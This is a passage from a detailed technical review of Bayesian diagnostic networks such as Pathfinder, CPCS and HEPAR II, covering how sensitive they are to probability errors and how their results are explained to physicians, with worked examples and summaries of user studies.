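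A pathologist could read the chart quickly and disagree with it, but it gave no medical reason for its bars. It did not show, for example, why prominent monocytoid cells were such strong evidence for AIDS when merged ones made no difference. The chart also covered only the two leading diseases, so a question that mainly helped to rule out a third would have looked pointless.

The program's reasoning also confused some users because early versions compared individual diseases, while pathologists often thought about groups of similar diseases and narrowed them down in stages. The team asked trainees and experts how they grouped diseases and then let users choose among several groupings.

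### Why Pathfinder did not recommend a diagnosis

Pathfinder had the information to recommend the diagnosis with the lowest expected harm, but the team did not have it do so. Patients differ in how they feel about the possible outcomes, and the team found that changing the harm assigned to those outcomes to suit a different patient could significantly change the recommended diagnosis.

In the example with 100 patients, suppose that unnecessary cancer treatment does only 5 units of harm. Diagnosing Hodgkin's disease in everyone now causes 450 units of harm, compared with 1,000 for mononucleosis, so the better diagnosis changes even with the same probabilities. Looking for the extra finding is still worthwhile because it reduces the harm from 450 to 245. In an informal study, the team likewise found that Pathfinder's questions depended little on the exact harms. The program often suggested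 similar findings even when the only error that counted was confusing a benign disease with a malignant one.

The team therefore still let Pathfinder choose questions, using Nathwani's preferences for every patient, but left the diagnosis to people. It hoped that pathologists would start reporting probabilities to the treating physicians, who could then discuss the options with the patient. Leaving the diagnosis to people also meant that a user could dispute a probability without working out how Nathwani's feelings about chemotherapy had affected it.

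### Intellipath and a test with 19 pathologists

In 1988 the American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling a commercial version, Intellipath, for personal computers. It came with a videodisc of images showing typical and unusual examples of each finding, to help pathologists who had trouble recognising them. About 200 pathologists were using it by the early 1990s, and there were versions for other tissues, including breast, bone and skin.

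In one comparison, a competing program called Professor Amadeus did much better than Intellipath, the commercial version of Pathfinder. Three pathologists of differing experience used a version of Intellipath on 57 lymph-node biopsies, and it was right in 63% to 72% of them. Professor Amadeus, which matched findings to defined patterns and did not use probabilities, was right in 93% to 96.5%. The evaluators suggested that Professor Amadeus had fewer errors in its knowledge base and handled the pathologists' entries better. Pathfinder's method calculated probabilities correctly, but that could not prevent either problem in Intellipath.

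A grant summary on Grantome describes plans for a randomized trial at several centres, with general pathologists as the users. Nathwani (1997), in *Evaluation of an Expert-System on Lymph-Node Pathology*, reported a test with 19 pathologists and 30 slides, using diagnoses that two experts had agreed on as the standard. Ten pathologists used Pathfinder for the first 15 slides while nine worked without it. The groups then swapped methods for the other 15. The share of correct diagnoses was:

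| | First 15 slides | Other 15 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Group that used Pathfinder first | 35% with Pathfinder | 37% without |
| Group that used Pathfinder second | 27% without | 44% with Pathfinder |

Pathologists were right 40% of the time with Pathfinder and 32% without it (p = 0.02). The group that started without the program improved by 17 percentage points, but probably not entirely because of the program, since results on the other 15 slides were better whether or not pathologists used it. Those slides may have been easier, or everyone may have benefited from practice. Comparing the groups on the same slides gives a more reliable estimate of how much Pathfinder helped. The group using it was ahead by 8 points the first time and 7 the second.

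Even with Pathfinder, the pathologists were wrong 60% of the time. Nathwani found that the program was significantly better than they were at diagnosing from a given set of findings, which suggests that many of the remaining errors arose earlier, when they read the slide and chose what to enter. Pathfinder could sometimes detect these mistakes because some combinations of findings fit no specific disease, and pathologists reported fewer such combinations after using it. But if the misread findings did fit a disease, the program would calculate exact probabilities from them.

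## The CPCS network: how exact do the probabilities have to be?

Nathwani gave Pathfinder a probability about every ten seconds, and the probabilities on QMR-DT's 40,740 links take only five values. Whether such rough numbers are good enough depends on how much an error in one of them affects the diagnosis. In the mid-1990s, members of the QMR-DT group tested this by introducing errors on purpose into the probabilities of CPCS, a smaller network that covered diseases of the liver and bile ducts.

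### States between disease and finding

CPCS stands for Computer-based Patient Case Simulation. Parker and Miller wrote the original knowledge base in the mid-1980s by extending INTERNIST-1. They used it to create simulated patients for medical students and to assess how the students managed them, which required more than lists of findings. INTERNIST-1 linked acute gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining that can cause bleeding, directly to pale skin and a low red-cell count. CPCS put anaemia between the disease and these two findings. It also included factors that make a disease more likely. The extra detail took about two person-years to add, and Parker and Miller thought that doing the same for the rest of INTERNIST-1 would be too much work.

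Pradhan, Provan and colleagues (1994) describe in *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* how they turned this knowledge base into a Bayesian network. A program did most of the conversion. The team then corrected the result by hand, removing spurious nodes and making sure that each node's values did not overlap. The network had 448 nodes and 908 arrows, and its diseases and intermediate states could be absent, mild, moderate or severe. The frequency ratings became link probabilities, as in QMR-DT, but the team still had to assess more than 560 priors and leaks.

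The noisy-OR rule handles only "present" and "absent", so the team used a generalization called noisy-MAX. Each cause independently produces some level of the effect, and the patient gets the most severe of these levels. Suppose disease A leaves a patient with anaemia no worse than mild 70% of the time, and disease B does so 90% of the time. Ignoring the leak, a patient with both diseases has anaemia no worse than mild 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9). If an effect and its four causes each have four levels, a full table needs 768 probabilities, while noisy-MAX needs 48.

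The team also wrote Netview, a program that displays only the part of the network a user selects. Four diseases in CPCS can enlarge the liver. If a physician wants to check just one of them, Netview adds the effect of the other three to the leak probability, so the smaller network still accounts for them.

In *Abstraction in Belief Networks*, Provan (1995) tested whether the intermediate states were worth the effort by removing them and multiplying the probabilities along each path. If gastritis causes anaemia with probability 0.5 and anaemia causes pale skin with probability 0.6, the new direct link from gastritis to pale skin has probability 0.3. The simplified networks gave the true diagnosis almost the same average probability as the originals. In the network with four diseases, the averages were 80.1% and 79.9% when only the patient's history was available. Acute viral hepatitis was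 an exception. With all the evidence, the simplified network gave it 1.2% and the original 0.45%, which is a large difference in proportion but hardly affects an average.

This is somewhat reassuring about QMR-DT, whose builders left out intermediate states such as high blood calcium. But Provan calculated the direct links from the richer network, so both versions were based on the same knowledge. An expert who judged the direct links separately might have given different numbers.

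### 273 networks with noise

In *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (1996), Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues used three parts of CPCS, which had two, three and four diseases and between 42 and 245 nodes. They multiplied the odds of each probability by a random factor, because adding noise directly to a probability could push it below 0 or above 1. The noise level, σ, is the standard deviation of the change in log₁₀ odds, so one unit is a tenfold change in the odds.

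The team used σ values of 1, 2 and 3, all very large. A link probability of 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1. With σ = 1, the noise changes those odds more than tenfold about a third of the time, moving the probability below 0.29 or above 0.97. With σ = 3, the noise moves it below 0.004 or above 0.9997 just as often.

For each noise level, the team made ten copies of each network with noise in the links, ten with noise in the leaks and ten with noise in the priors. With the three originals, this gave 273 networks. There were too few real cases to test them on, so the team used the full CPCS network to generate artificial patients. They revealed each patient's findings in five stages, from the symptoms a patient would volunteer to the results of biopsies.

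The score was the average probability that a network gave to the truth. If a patient had hepatitis, the network's score was the probability it gave to hepatitis, and if not, the probability it gave to its absence. With all the findings and no noise, the three networks averaged 0.978. More noise consistently lowered the score, but Henrion and colleagues found the loss surprisingly small. Noise in the links lowered scores the most overall, although scores also fell sharply when the leaks or priors had noise of σ = 3.

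Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996), in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, reported three further tests. Even drastic changes to how frequency ratings were converted to probabilities reduced performance only modestly. Testing the networks on patients with diseases missing from the networks also reduced performance only modestly. Replacing the four levels of severity with "present" and "absent" had no significant effect.

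These experiments assumed that the original CPCS was right, since it had generated the simulated patients. They measured how far a corrupted copy departed from the original, not how well either described real people. The test networks also had at most four diseases, compared with 534 in QMR-DT, so there were few wrong diagnoses that an error could rank above the right one.

### How a changed link moves a diagnosis

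Suppose a disease has a prior of 2% and causes a finding with probability 0.5, and the finding's leak is 1%. The table gives the probability of the disease in a patient with the finding, and how it changes if the correct link probability is 0.2 or 0.8 instead. In the second row, the patient also has another finding, with a link probability of 0.5 and a leak of 1%.

| | Link 0.2 | Link 0.5 | Link 0.8 |
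|---|---|---|---|
| One finding | 30% | 51% | 62% |
| Two findings | 96% | 98% | 99% |

The error matters when there is one finding, but a second finding makes the diagnosis nearly certain, and the same error then hardly changes its probability. One reason Henrion and colleagues gave for their result was that many of the probabilities in their tests were already close to 0 or 1, where such errors have little effect.

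The first row also helps explain why noise in the links lowered the scores. An error downwards subtracts 21 points, while an error upwards of the same size in odds adds only 11. Noise in the links therefore weakens the evidence on average, so the networks gave lower probabilities to diseases the patients had. Noise in the leaks instead made diseases the patients did not have look more likely.

Now suppose the patient with two findings lacks a third that the disease nearly always causes. QMR-DT would convert an INTERNIST-1 frequency of 5 to a link probability of 0.985, and the missing finding would then lower the probability of the disease from 98% to 44%. If the true link probability is 0.999, the probability of the disease should fall to 5%, so an error of 0.014 in the link changes the result by 39 percentage points.

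In *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2002), Chan and Darwiche proved that changing one probability can multiply or divide the odds of a diagnosis by no more than the factor by which that probability's own odds changed. Between 0.985 and 0.999, the odds of the link rise from 66:1 to 999:1, a factor of 15. The odds of the disease in this example also fell by a factor of 15, which is about the largest change the theorem allows.

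The limit applies to any Bayesian network and can be calculated without running inference. If a program reports a 90% probability, an error in one stored number can move the result outside the range from 85% to 95% only if that number's odds are off by a factor of at least about 1.6. The correct value could therefore be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.61 for a stored 0.50, but only from about 0.006 to 0.016 for a stored 0.01. The limit covers only one error at a time, though, and in a network like QMR-DT most of the numbers are probably at least slightly wrong.

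### What an average can hide

Henrion and colleagues gave another, less comforting reason for their result. Suppose 70% of patients with certain findings have a disease. Program A always reports 70%. Program B reports 100% for a randomly chosen half of these patients and 40% for the rest. Both programs have an average score of 0.58, because B's errors cancel out.

They do not cancel out for the patients. If a physician treats anyone with a probability above 50%, program A gets everyone treated, while program B leaves half untreated for no medical reason. A third program that always reported 100% would score 0.70, better than the correct answer. Henrion and colleagues acknowledged that their measure could give a noisy network a higher score for disagreeing with the original.

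Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, argued that differences in sensitivity found by adding noise may be valid only while the noisy values cluster around a single peak. At σ = 1 and above, the values gather near 0 and 1 instead. Henrion and colleagues used only noise of σ = 1 or more, so their finding that links matter more than leaks or priors may not hold for errors of a realistic size.

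Oniśko and Druzdzel repeated the test on HEPAR II, a network for 11 liver diseases with 70 variables. Experts had spent about 50 hours helping to draw its arrows, and its probabilities came from the records of 699 patients at a clinic in Warsaw. *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (2024) reports that the average probability of the true disease rose as they added noise. They thought this was because the noise tended to raise the low priors of all the diseases. But in individual patients, noise changed which disease ranked first.

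They then counted correct diagnoses in HEPAR II and seven smaller networks. Accuracy fell as noise increased, but only slightly while σ was below about 0.2. With σ at 0.2, a link probability of 0.80 typically stays between 0.72 and 0.86. In HEPAR II, noise in the laboratory findings reduced accuracy the most. Laboratory findings were also the entries physicians most often had to change when they updated QMR's profiles.

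### Pathfinder with small errors

An earlier experiment seemed to show that even tiny errors in the probabilities do serious harm. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder*, Ng and Abramson (1990) added random noise directly to Pathfinder's probabilities and ran 60 classic cases with known diagnoses. The original network was right in 98.3% of them. Accuracy fell to 90.0% when the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.005, and to 36.7% when the standard deviation was 0.25. With completely random probabilities, the program could barely tell diseases apart.

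An error of 0.005 would make almost no difference to a probability of 0.5, but some of Nathwani's probabilities were around one in a million, and adding 0.005 to one of those makes it about 5,000 times as large. On the scale that Henrion and colleagues used, that is a change of 3.7, more than the standard deviation of their most extreme noise. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two experiments may therefore come from how they changed very small probabilities.

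Ng and Abramson concluded that Nathwani's probabilities were so good that refining them further would probably not help. Their test shows that the probabilities were informative, since corrupting them made the diagnoses worse. But Pathfinder's builders had already adjusted some probabilities after wrong diagnoses on test cases, and classic cases are likely to match the expert's descriptions of the diseases. Refining the probabilities may therefore help less on these 60 cases than in ordinary practice.

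Ng and Abramson had not built Pathfinder, and they pointed out that outsiders like them could run such an experiment largely because the network's numbers were open to inspection.

### Rounding to zero

In *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy* (2011), Oniśko and Druzdzel examined the same question by rounding all 2,139 of HEPAR II's probabilities more and more coarsely and counting how often the most probable disease was the right one. They then repeated the test, replacing every zero that rounding had created with a tiny probability, such as 0.001.

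| Probabilities rounded to | Correct, with new zeros | Correct, with zeros replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 0.01 | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Nearest 0.1 | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| Nearest 0.2 | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| Nearest 0.5 | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 0 or 1 | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Rounding the probabilities to the nearest tenth halved the accuracy, and nearly all of that loss came from probabilities that were rounded to zero. If 4% of patients with a disease have a certain finding, rounding turns the 4% into zero, and the finding then rules out the disease regardless of what else the patient has. QMR-DT's zero prior for primary aldosteronism in men likewise ruled out that disease in any man, regardless of his findings.

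The bottom right figure comes from a version in which every probability was either almost 0 or almost 1, yet the network still picked the right disease out of 11 in nearly half of the patients. This version kept the same arrows and the broad distinction between likely and unlikely findings.

### Arrows and assumptions

Results like these led many people to believe that a network's structure matters more than its exact numbers. Heckerman and Shwe's comparison of three models supports this, since changing only the assumptions about how diseases combine led to very different diagnoses. But they kept the numbers the same throughout, so the comparison doesn't show how much the numbers matter.

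*Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure* notes that this belief was popular, but that nobody had studied errors in the structure as systematically as several groups had studied noise in the probabilities. Provan's experiment shows that the effect of a structural change depends on which change is made. Removing every intermediate state altered the structure of CPCS a great deal but hardly affected the diagnoses.

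A network's structure can also be hard to separate from its numbers. A missing arrow in QMR-DT is the same as a link with a probability of zero, so leaving out a link can do much more harm than estimating its probability roughly.

### Finding the numbers that matter

Sensitivity analysis looks for the particular numbers that could change a patient's result. The program varies one probability while keeping the others fixed, apart from those that must change with it to keep a total of 100%. The probability of a diagnosis then follows a simple formula in the varied number x:

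$$P(\text{diagnosis}\mid\text{findings})=\frac{ax+b}{cx+d}$$

The program only has to calculate the diagnosis for a few values of x to find a, b, c and d, and can then predict the result for every other value.

Van der Gaag and Renooij (2001), in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, applied this to a network that determines how far a cancer of the oesophagus has spread. Two specialists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute had helped to build the network, which had 932 probabilities. Before the researchers entered any findings, 206 of these could affect the probabilities of the six stages of the cancer. When they entered the findings of 156 real patients, the influential probabilities differed from patient to patient, and there were as many as 826.

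The stored probability that a CT scan wrongly shows the tumour invading the tissues in the middle of the chest was 0.05. For one patient, lowering it to 0.048 changed the most likely stage, which could have changed the treatment. Van der Gaag and Renooij presented their results as contradicting the CPCS findings.

The reported slopes imply that a change of 0.002 would have moved the probability of either leading stage by less than 0.3 percentage points, so the two must have been almost tied. This makes the example less alarming than it sounds, because a physician who saw both probabilities would have known that the choice was close. Another patient's result was more worrying, because the probability of the most advanced stage changed about seven times as fast as the chance of a false-positive lung X-ray. An error of 0.01 in that chance could therefore move the probability of that stage by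 roughly 7 percentage points.

Both numbers are small false-positive rates and have much the same role as the leaks in QMR-DT, which were among the least well-supported numbers in that network. In the worked example with one finding, reducing the leak from 1% to 0.1% would raise the probability of the disease from 51% to 91%.

A physician can also start from a result that looks wrong. Chan and Darwiche's program, SamIam, lists the changes to single numbers that would correct it. In a small example about fire alarms, the network gave a 25% probability of fire, which they thought should be at least 50%. The program listed five changes. They dismissed three as unreasonable, including one that raised the chance of people leaving a building without an alarm from 0.1% to 92%. The remaining options were to raise the prior probability of fire from 1% to 3% or to lower the chance of smoke without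 fire from 1% to 0.3%. The program could not determine which was right, but only two numbers were left to look up.

Such analyses were slow on large networks. *The YODO algorithm* (Ballester-Ripoll, 2023) describes a method that measures the influence of every probability in a single pass, and reports tests on networks with up to 100,000 probabilities. QMR-DT has fewer, but the method relies on exact inference, so it could still be impractical for patients with many positive findings.

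### Probabilities from records and language models

HEPAR II's probabilities come from patient records, so an auditor with access to the records can recount any of them. But all 2,139 probabilities were calculated from 699 patients, and some of those for uncommon diseases must rest on only a few patients. With its original probabilities, the network ranked the right disease first in about 60% of patients and in the top four in 84%. For their 2024 experiments, Oniśko and Druzdzel recalculated the probabilities for each patient without that patient's own record, so that the patient's known diagnosis could not inflate the network's accuracy.

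Language models are a newer source of probabilities. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) proposes using their estimates in place of an expert's and then adjusting them with data. This gave better probabilities than the data alone, even with many samples.

A common way to combine the two is to treat the estimate as data from a small number of extra patients. Suppose a language model puts the frequency of a finding at 40% and the builder gives this the weight of 10 patients. If 3 of 20 real patients have the finding, the combined figure is 7 out of 30, or 23%. If 300 of 2,000 real patients have it, the combined figure is 15%, and the estimate hardly matters. The language model therefore has the most influence on rare diseases, where an auditor has the fewest records to check it against. Its estimate also comes without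 a source such as "15/31 cases", and any source it gave when asked would need checking too.

### Which errors an audit should look for

An auditor does not have to check all 40,740 links with equal care. Zeros should be checked first, followed by missing entries, small false-positive rates and links close to 1. Smaller errors, such as 0.5 in place of 0.6, can usually wait. Sensitivity analysis can also pick out the numbers that matter for a particular patient.

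The same tolerance makes accuracy poor evidence that the numbers are right. When Oniśko and Druzdzel changed every probability in HEPAR II to almost 0 or almost 1, the right disease was still among the top four in 74% of patients, down from 84%. Someone who knew only the 74% would have had little reason to suspect that a link probability had been changed from 0.55 to 0.999.

Random noise also doesn't simulate errors that are all in the same direction. Suppose ten findings each multiply the odds of a disease, and each multiplier is wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, they partly cancel, and the final odds are typically wrong by a factor of about 3.6. If all ten multipliers are too high, the final odds are too high by a factor of 58, and a disease with a true probability of 50% appears to have a probability of 98%.

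Researchers have tested some errors of this kind. Changing how frequency ratings were converted in CPCS altered many links at once, and the average score fell only modestly. Oniśko and Druzdzel also simulated experts whose probabilities are too extreme or too cautious. Overconfidence did less harm than random noise, and underconfidence did more. Neither test covers an expert who overestimates how often the findings of one disease occur, perhaps from working at a referral hospital that sees mostly severe cases of it.

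An auditor who checks links one at a time could easily miss an error that they share. QMR-DT gives every link with a frequency of 3 a probability of 0.50, so the auditor would expect most of these links to be slightly off. But if reliable patient counts for 50 of them averaged 0.42, the shared value would be too high for thousands of unchecked links as well.

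## Explaining a network's result to a physician: methods and experiments

A physician who sees a surprising diagnosis on the screen usually wants to know which of the patient's findings led to it. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a diagnostic program from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its advice ranked first, with an average rating of 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked fourteenth, at −0.45.

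The sample was not typical of the profession. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and the other 61 taught at its medical school or practised nearby. They also described what they would want from a program, which may differ from what they would use.

Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a program justify its advice in understandable and persuasive terms. Those aims conflict when the advice is wrong, because a persuasive explanation then does harm.

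### Weight of evidence

For the appendicitis patient in the first worked example, each finding multiplied the odds of the disease. Logarithms turn these multiplications into a sum. A finding's weight of evidence for a disease is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, the number by which it multiplies the odds:

$$W=\log_2\frac{P(F\mid D)}{P(F\mid\text{not }D)}$$

With logarithms to base 2, a weight of +1 doubles the odds and a weight of −1 halves them.

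| | Odds or multiplier | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before any findings | 1 to 3 | −1.6 |
| Tenderness | × 4 | +2.0 |
| Loss of appetite | × 2 | +1.0 |
| Total | 8 to 3 | +1.4 |

The total corresponds to a probability of 73%, as before. A normal appetite would also be evidence, but against appendicitis. It occurs in 40% of patients with appendicitis and 70% of the others, so its weight is −0.8, and the probability would be 43%.

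Suermondt and Cooper note in *An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference* that GLADYS, a program for indigestion developed in Glasgow, was already explaining its conclusions in 1984 with a table of the findings for and against them. A physician can read such a table in seconds and see which entry to dispute.

The weights add up because the two findings are independent, both among patients with appendicitis and among those without it. If there are several candidate diseases and each patient has only one, the weights still add up exactly in a table that compares just two of the diseases. Pathfinder's bar charts showed comparisons of this kind.

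### Competing diseases have no fixed weights

The table stops working when a patient can have several diseases that cause the same finding. In the QMR-DT example, diseases A and B each had a prior probability of 2%. A caused the shared finding with probability 50% and B with probability 20%, and the leak was 1%. The weight of that finding for A depends on what the physician knows about B:

| Status of B | Chance of the finding with A | Chance without A | Weight for A |
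|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 50.7% | 1.4% | +5.2 |
| Absent | 50.5% | 1.0% | +5.7 |
| Present | 60.4% | 20.8% | +1.5 |

The finding multiplies the odds of A by about 36 if nobody has tested for B, but by less than three once a biopsy has proved B.

The order of the findings then also matters. Take a patient with the shared finding and a biopsy that proves B. If the program counts the shared finding first, that finding gets +5.2 and the biopsy gets −3.6. If it counts the biopsy first, the biopsy gets 0, because B alone doesn't change the probability of A, and the shared finding gets +1.5. Both orders add up to about +1.5 and leave A with a probability of 5.6%. But a physician would think the shared finding was strong evidence for A after reading the first explanation, and weak evidence after reading the second.

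Lacave and Díez, in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, found this dependence on order in a "balance sheet" that Madigan and colleagues designed for networks. A program can avoid it by averaging over all orders, as SHAP does. In this example, the averages are +3.4 for the finding and −1.8 for the biopsy. They add up to the correct total, but they don't show that the biopsy has an effect because B can cause the same finding. *Clinicians’ Voice* (2024), an interview study, suggests that clinicians can find importance scores of this general kind unbelievable because they are so simple.

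In QMR-DT, the average finding has about ten possible causes, so how strongly it supports any one disease depends on what the physician knows about the others.

### Removing findings and tracing paths

Suermondt's program INSITE explains a result by temporarily removing one or more findings, recalculating the probability of the disease, and measuring the change. For the patient with the shared finding and the biopsy, disease A has a probability of 5.6%. Without the finding it would be 2%, and without the biopsy 43%. The finding therefore supports A, and the biopsy counts against it.

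INSITE then looks for the paths through which each finding affects the result. It discards any path containing a variable whose probability has hardly changed, and tests the remaining paths by removing arrows. In this example, the path runs from the biopsy to B, then to the shared finding, then to A. INSITE highlights such paths on the screen and describes them in sentences assembled from ready-made pieces.

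Removing findings one at a time can make important findings seem irrelevant. Suppose a patient has tenderness and pain on coughing, which always occur together, and the network represents this correctly. The probability of appendicitis is 57%. Removing either finding leaves it at 57%, because the other gives the same information, but removing both lowers it to 25%.

INSITE can test groups of findings to avoid this, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of findings. The 23 cases in the comparison of QMR-DT with QMR had an average of 38 findings, present and absent. Thirty-eight findings can form about 275 billion groups, and each group needs a new calculation.

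Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, chose speed instead. Their method removes only one finding at a time, and they accept that it will therefore miss some influences. It first lists the important findings for and against the prediction, then the intermediate states closest to the prediction in the network, and finally how the findings affected those states. They applied it to a network that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, in injured patients. For one patient, the explanation listed a low consciousness score and blood in the chest as reasons for a higher risk, and the absence of a long-bone fracture as a reason against.

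Paths can expose some faults in QMR-DT. A physician who saw an arrow from heart attack to smoking would probably object that it points the wrong way. A missing arrow is harder to notice because there is nothing to highlight. When QMR-DT misdiagnosed secondary pulmonary hypertension as the primary form, INSITE could have shown how the findings favoured the primary form. The physician would still have had to notice, without help from INSITE, that the network had no link between the patient's narrowed heart valve and the secondary form.

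### Words and stories

In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, first presented in 1990, Henrion and Druzdzel (2013) began with how people reason, recording them as they thought aloud about problems like this one. Harry is visiting a new acquaintance and starts to sneeze, which could mean a cold or an allergy to a cat. He notices small paw prints on the furniture, and then hears a small dog bark in the next room.

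Most people correctly judged that the paw prints made a cold less likely and that the barking made it more likely again. They almost never used numbers. Some reasoned from one event to the next that the barking suggested a dog, which would account for the paw prints and make a cat less likely, so a cold became a better explanation for the sneezing. More often, people imagined and compared complete stories that fitted the facts. Henrion and Druzdzel turned each strategy into a way of explaining a network.

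The step-by-step version shows the direction of each effect but not its size. In the sneezing example, the network's probability of a cold is 52% after the sneeze, about 27% after the paw prints and 44% after the barking, but the explanation would give only "less likely" and "more likely". The method also worked only for networks with a single path between any two variables. Lacave and Díez add that when one influence raises a probability and another lowers it, this kind of reasoning often does not show which effect is larger. Such conflicts would be common in QMR-DT, where many diseases share several findings.

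The other version displays the most probable stories. After the sneeze alone, two dominate. In one, Harry has a cold and there is no cat (47%). In the other, he has no cold and a cat has caused an allergy (48%). The program then explains that the two are so close because a cold and a cat are each much less likely to be present than absent.

The display is easy to follow as long as a few stories account for most of the probability. If a patient might have any combination of ten unrelated diseases, each with a probability of 50%, there are 1,024 equally probable stories, and the four on the screen would account for less than half a percent of the probability.

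Henrion and Druzdzel also translated probabilities into words, such as "very unlikely" for 0.08. They warned that people understand these phrases differently, and that "uncommon" means something quite different to nuclear safety engineers than to physicians. Their program could print the number beside the phrase.

### The most probable combination

Many researchers use "explanation" to mean the most probable combination of diseases given the findings. This combination can include a disease that the patient probably does not have, although such an explanation seems to be what a physician wants.

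Of the 2,382 patients with the finding shared by A and B, 990 have only A, 960 have neither disease, 408 have only B and 24 have both. The most probable combination is A alone, at 42%, even though 57% of these patients do not have A. A physician who saw only that combination would not know that "neither disease" was almost as probable, at 40%.

Lacave and Díez point out that methods for finding the best combination do not explain why it is better than the others. A physician who disputes the result gets at most a list of alternatives. Lacave and Díez also found that no explanation method for Bayesian networks at the time offered a real dialogue or adapted its explanations to what the user already knew.

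### Understanding, agreement and finding errors

An explanation may help physicians understand how a network reached its result. It may also make them more likely to agree with the result, or better at noticing when it is wrong. Experiments need to measure these effects separately.

Suppose a network is right in 80 of 100 cases, and physicians accept its diagnosis 60% of the time whether it is right or wrong. They accept 48 correct diagnoses and 12 wrong ones. Now compare two kinds of explanation:

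| | Correct diagnoses accepted (of 80) | Wrong diagnoses accepted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 |
| Explanation that makes all advice more convincing | 64 | 16 |
| Explanation that helps physicians judge the advice | 64 | 6 |

An experiment that used only the 80 cases the network got right would give both explanations the same score.

The 1993 experiment by Suermondt and Cooper used only cases of that kind. Six anaesthesia residents and seven medical students each assessed ten written cases of patients undergoing surgery. After giving a first opinion, they consulted ALARM, a network of 37 variables for monitoring patients. For half of the cases they saw only its probabilities, and for the other half they could also ask INSITE to explain them. They then gave a second opinion. This produced 65 assessments of each kind, apart from one missing set of ratings:

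| | ALARM alone | ALARM with INSITE |
|---|---|---|
| Added a new incorrect diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Became more confident | 19 | 31 |
| Became less confident | 10 | 4 |
| Rated ALARM's model as too simple | 14 | 24 |
| Rated the presentation better than "clear" | 0 | 8 |

The explanations seem to have kept people from adding wrong diagnoses, but the evidence is weaker than the published p-value of 0.03 suggests. That value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.06. The 130 assessments also came from just thirteen people, so they were not independent.

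Suermondt and Cooper had checked in advance that ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first in every case, because they did not want to mislead anyone. They acknowledged that an improvement would therefore mean closer agreement with the program. The increase in confidence is also desirable only when the program's diagnosis is correct. They left it to later research to determine whether INSITE would create false confidence in a wrong conclusion or help people reject it.

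The ratings of ALARM's model are the most interesting result for an auditor. People who saw explanations called the model too simple more often than those who didn't, although both groups rated the same network and it had reached the right answer. The explanations may have shown them how many possibilities the model left out. However, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), and calling a model too simple doesn't identify which of its numbers is wrong.

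### Later experiments

Kyrimi and colleagues ran a similar test with 16 clinicians and ten real trauma cases. A separate group of clinicians had again selected only cases that the network predicted correctly. Explanations did not significantly change how much the participants trusted the predictions (p = 0.82), and nobody changed their plan for the patient. For patients with coagulopathy, clinicians who saw an explanation judged the risk higher than those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.048). Explanations had no corresponding benefit for patients without it. A single result so close to the significance threshold, among several comparisons, is weak evidence.

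The researchers also compared the explanations with the clinicians' own reasoning. In 71% of responses, the explanation included at least half of the findings that the clinician had called important. But the method was set to list at least half of the patient's findings, and the scoring did not penalize extra ones, so a program that listed every finding would have scored 100%.

The clinicians' comments were more revealing. One asked whether a lactate level of 4.5 would count against coagulopathy and 4.6 in favour of it. This is a good question about how the network handles a continuous measurement, and it could help someone find a fault in it. Others found the most detailed level of explanation too wordy. Kyrimi and colleagues thought the explanations might have had so little effect because the participants were experienced and the cases mostly matched what they expected.

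Other researchers have focused on understanding. Elsaesser's *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference* (1987) reported that explaining Bayes' rule helped people new to it understand it better. *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022) surveyed people on how well they thought they understood four kinds of explanation. *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations* (2025) tested text alongside coloured and animated parts of a network, which the researchers had prepared by hand.

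Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, developed a method for describing the paths of evidence in sentences. They compared it with a simple before-and-after display and with part of Kyrimi's method, using a small teaching network about lung disease. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how well each explanation helped them understand the change in probability. The new method averaged 4.1, the display 3.24 and the part of Kyrimi's method 3.15. But the 21 participants whose answers were counted worked in computing and engineering, and the test did not measure whether they had actually understood the change.

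The explanations also only approximated the network's calculation. When Sevilla and colleagues added up the effects of their arguments on seven networks, the probabilities differed from those of a standard inference method by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. The arguments tended to overstate the strength of the evidence, so an auditor who relied on them could fault the network for giving evidence more weight than it actually did.

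All these explanations came from templates or from the researchers. None of the studies cited here gave clinicians a language model's explanation of a Bayesian network. A language model could answer follow-up questions, which the older programs could not do well, but it could also give a reason that the network never used. If asked why QMR-DT linked hyperparathyroidism to muscle weakness, it might mention high blood calcium. That answer is medically correct but misdescribes the calculation, because QMR-DT has no calcium node between the two.

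### The experiment that is missing

None of the studies cited here planted errors in a large diagnostic network and counted how many of them physicians found. The closest human evidence comes from network builders. Lacave and Díez report that the explanation functions of Elvira, a program for editing networks, helped to debug HEPAR II, but they do not say how many errors these functions revealed or missed.

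Liu and Yang (2026) ran such a test on language models in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained small neural networks on simulated patients to predict deaths after a brain haemorrhage. For one network, they altered the records to omit many deaths among women farmers over 65. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, identified this group in all six attempts when it could run calculations. It did as well when it could only request the network's predictions as when it could also inspect the stored weights.

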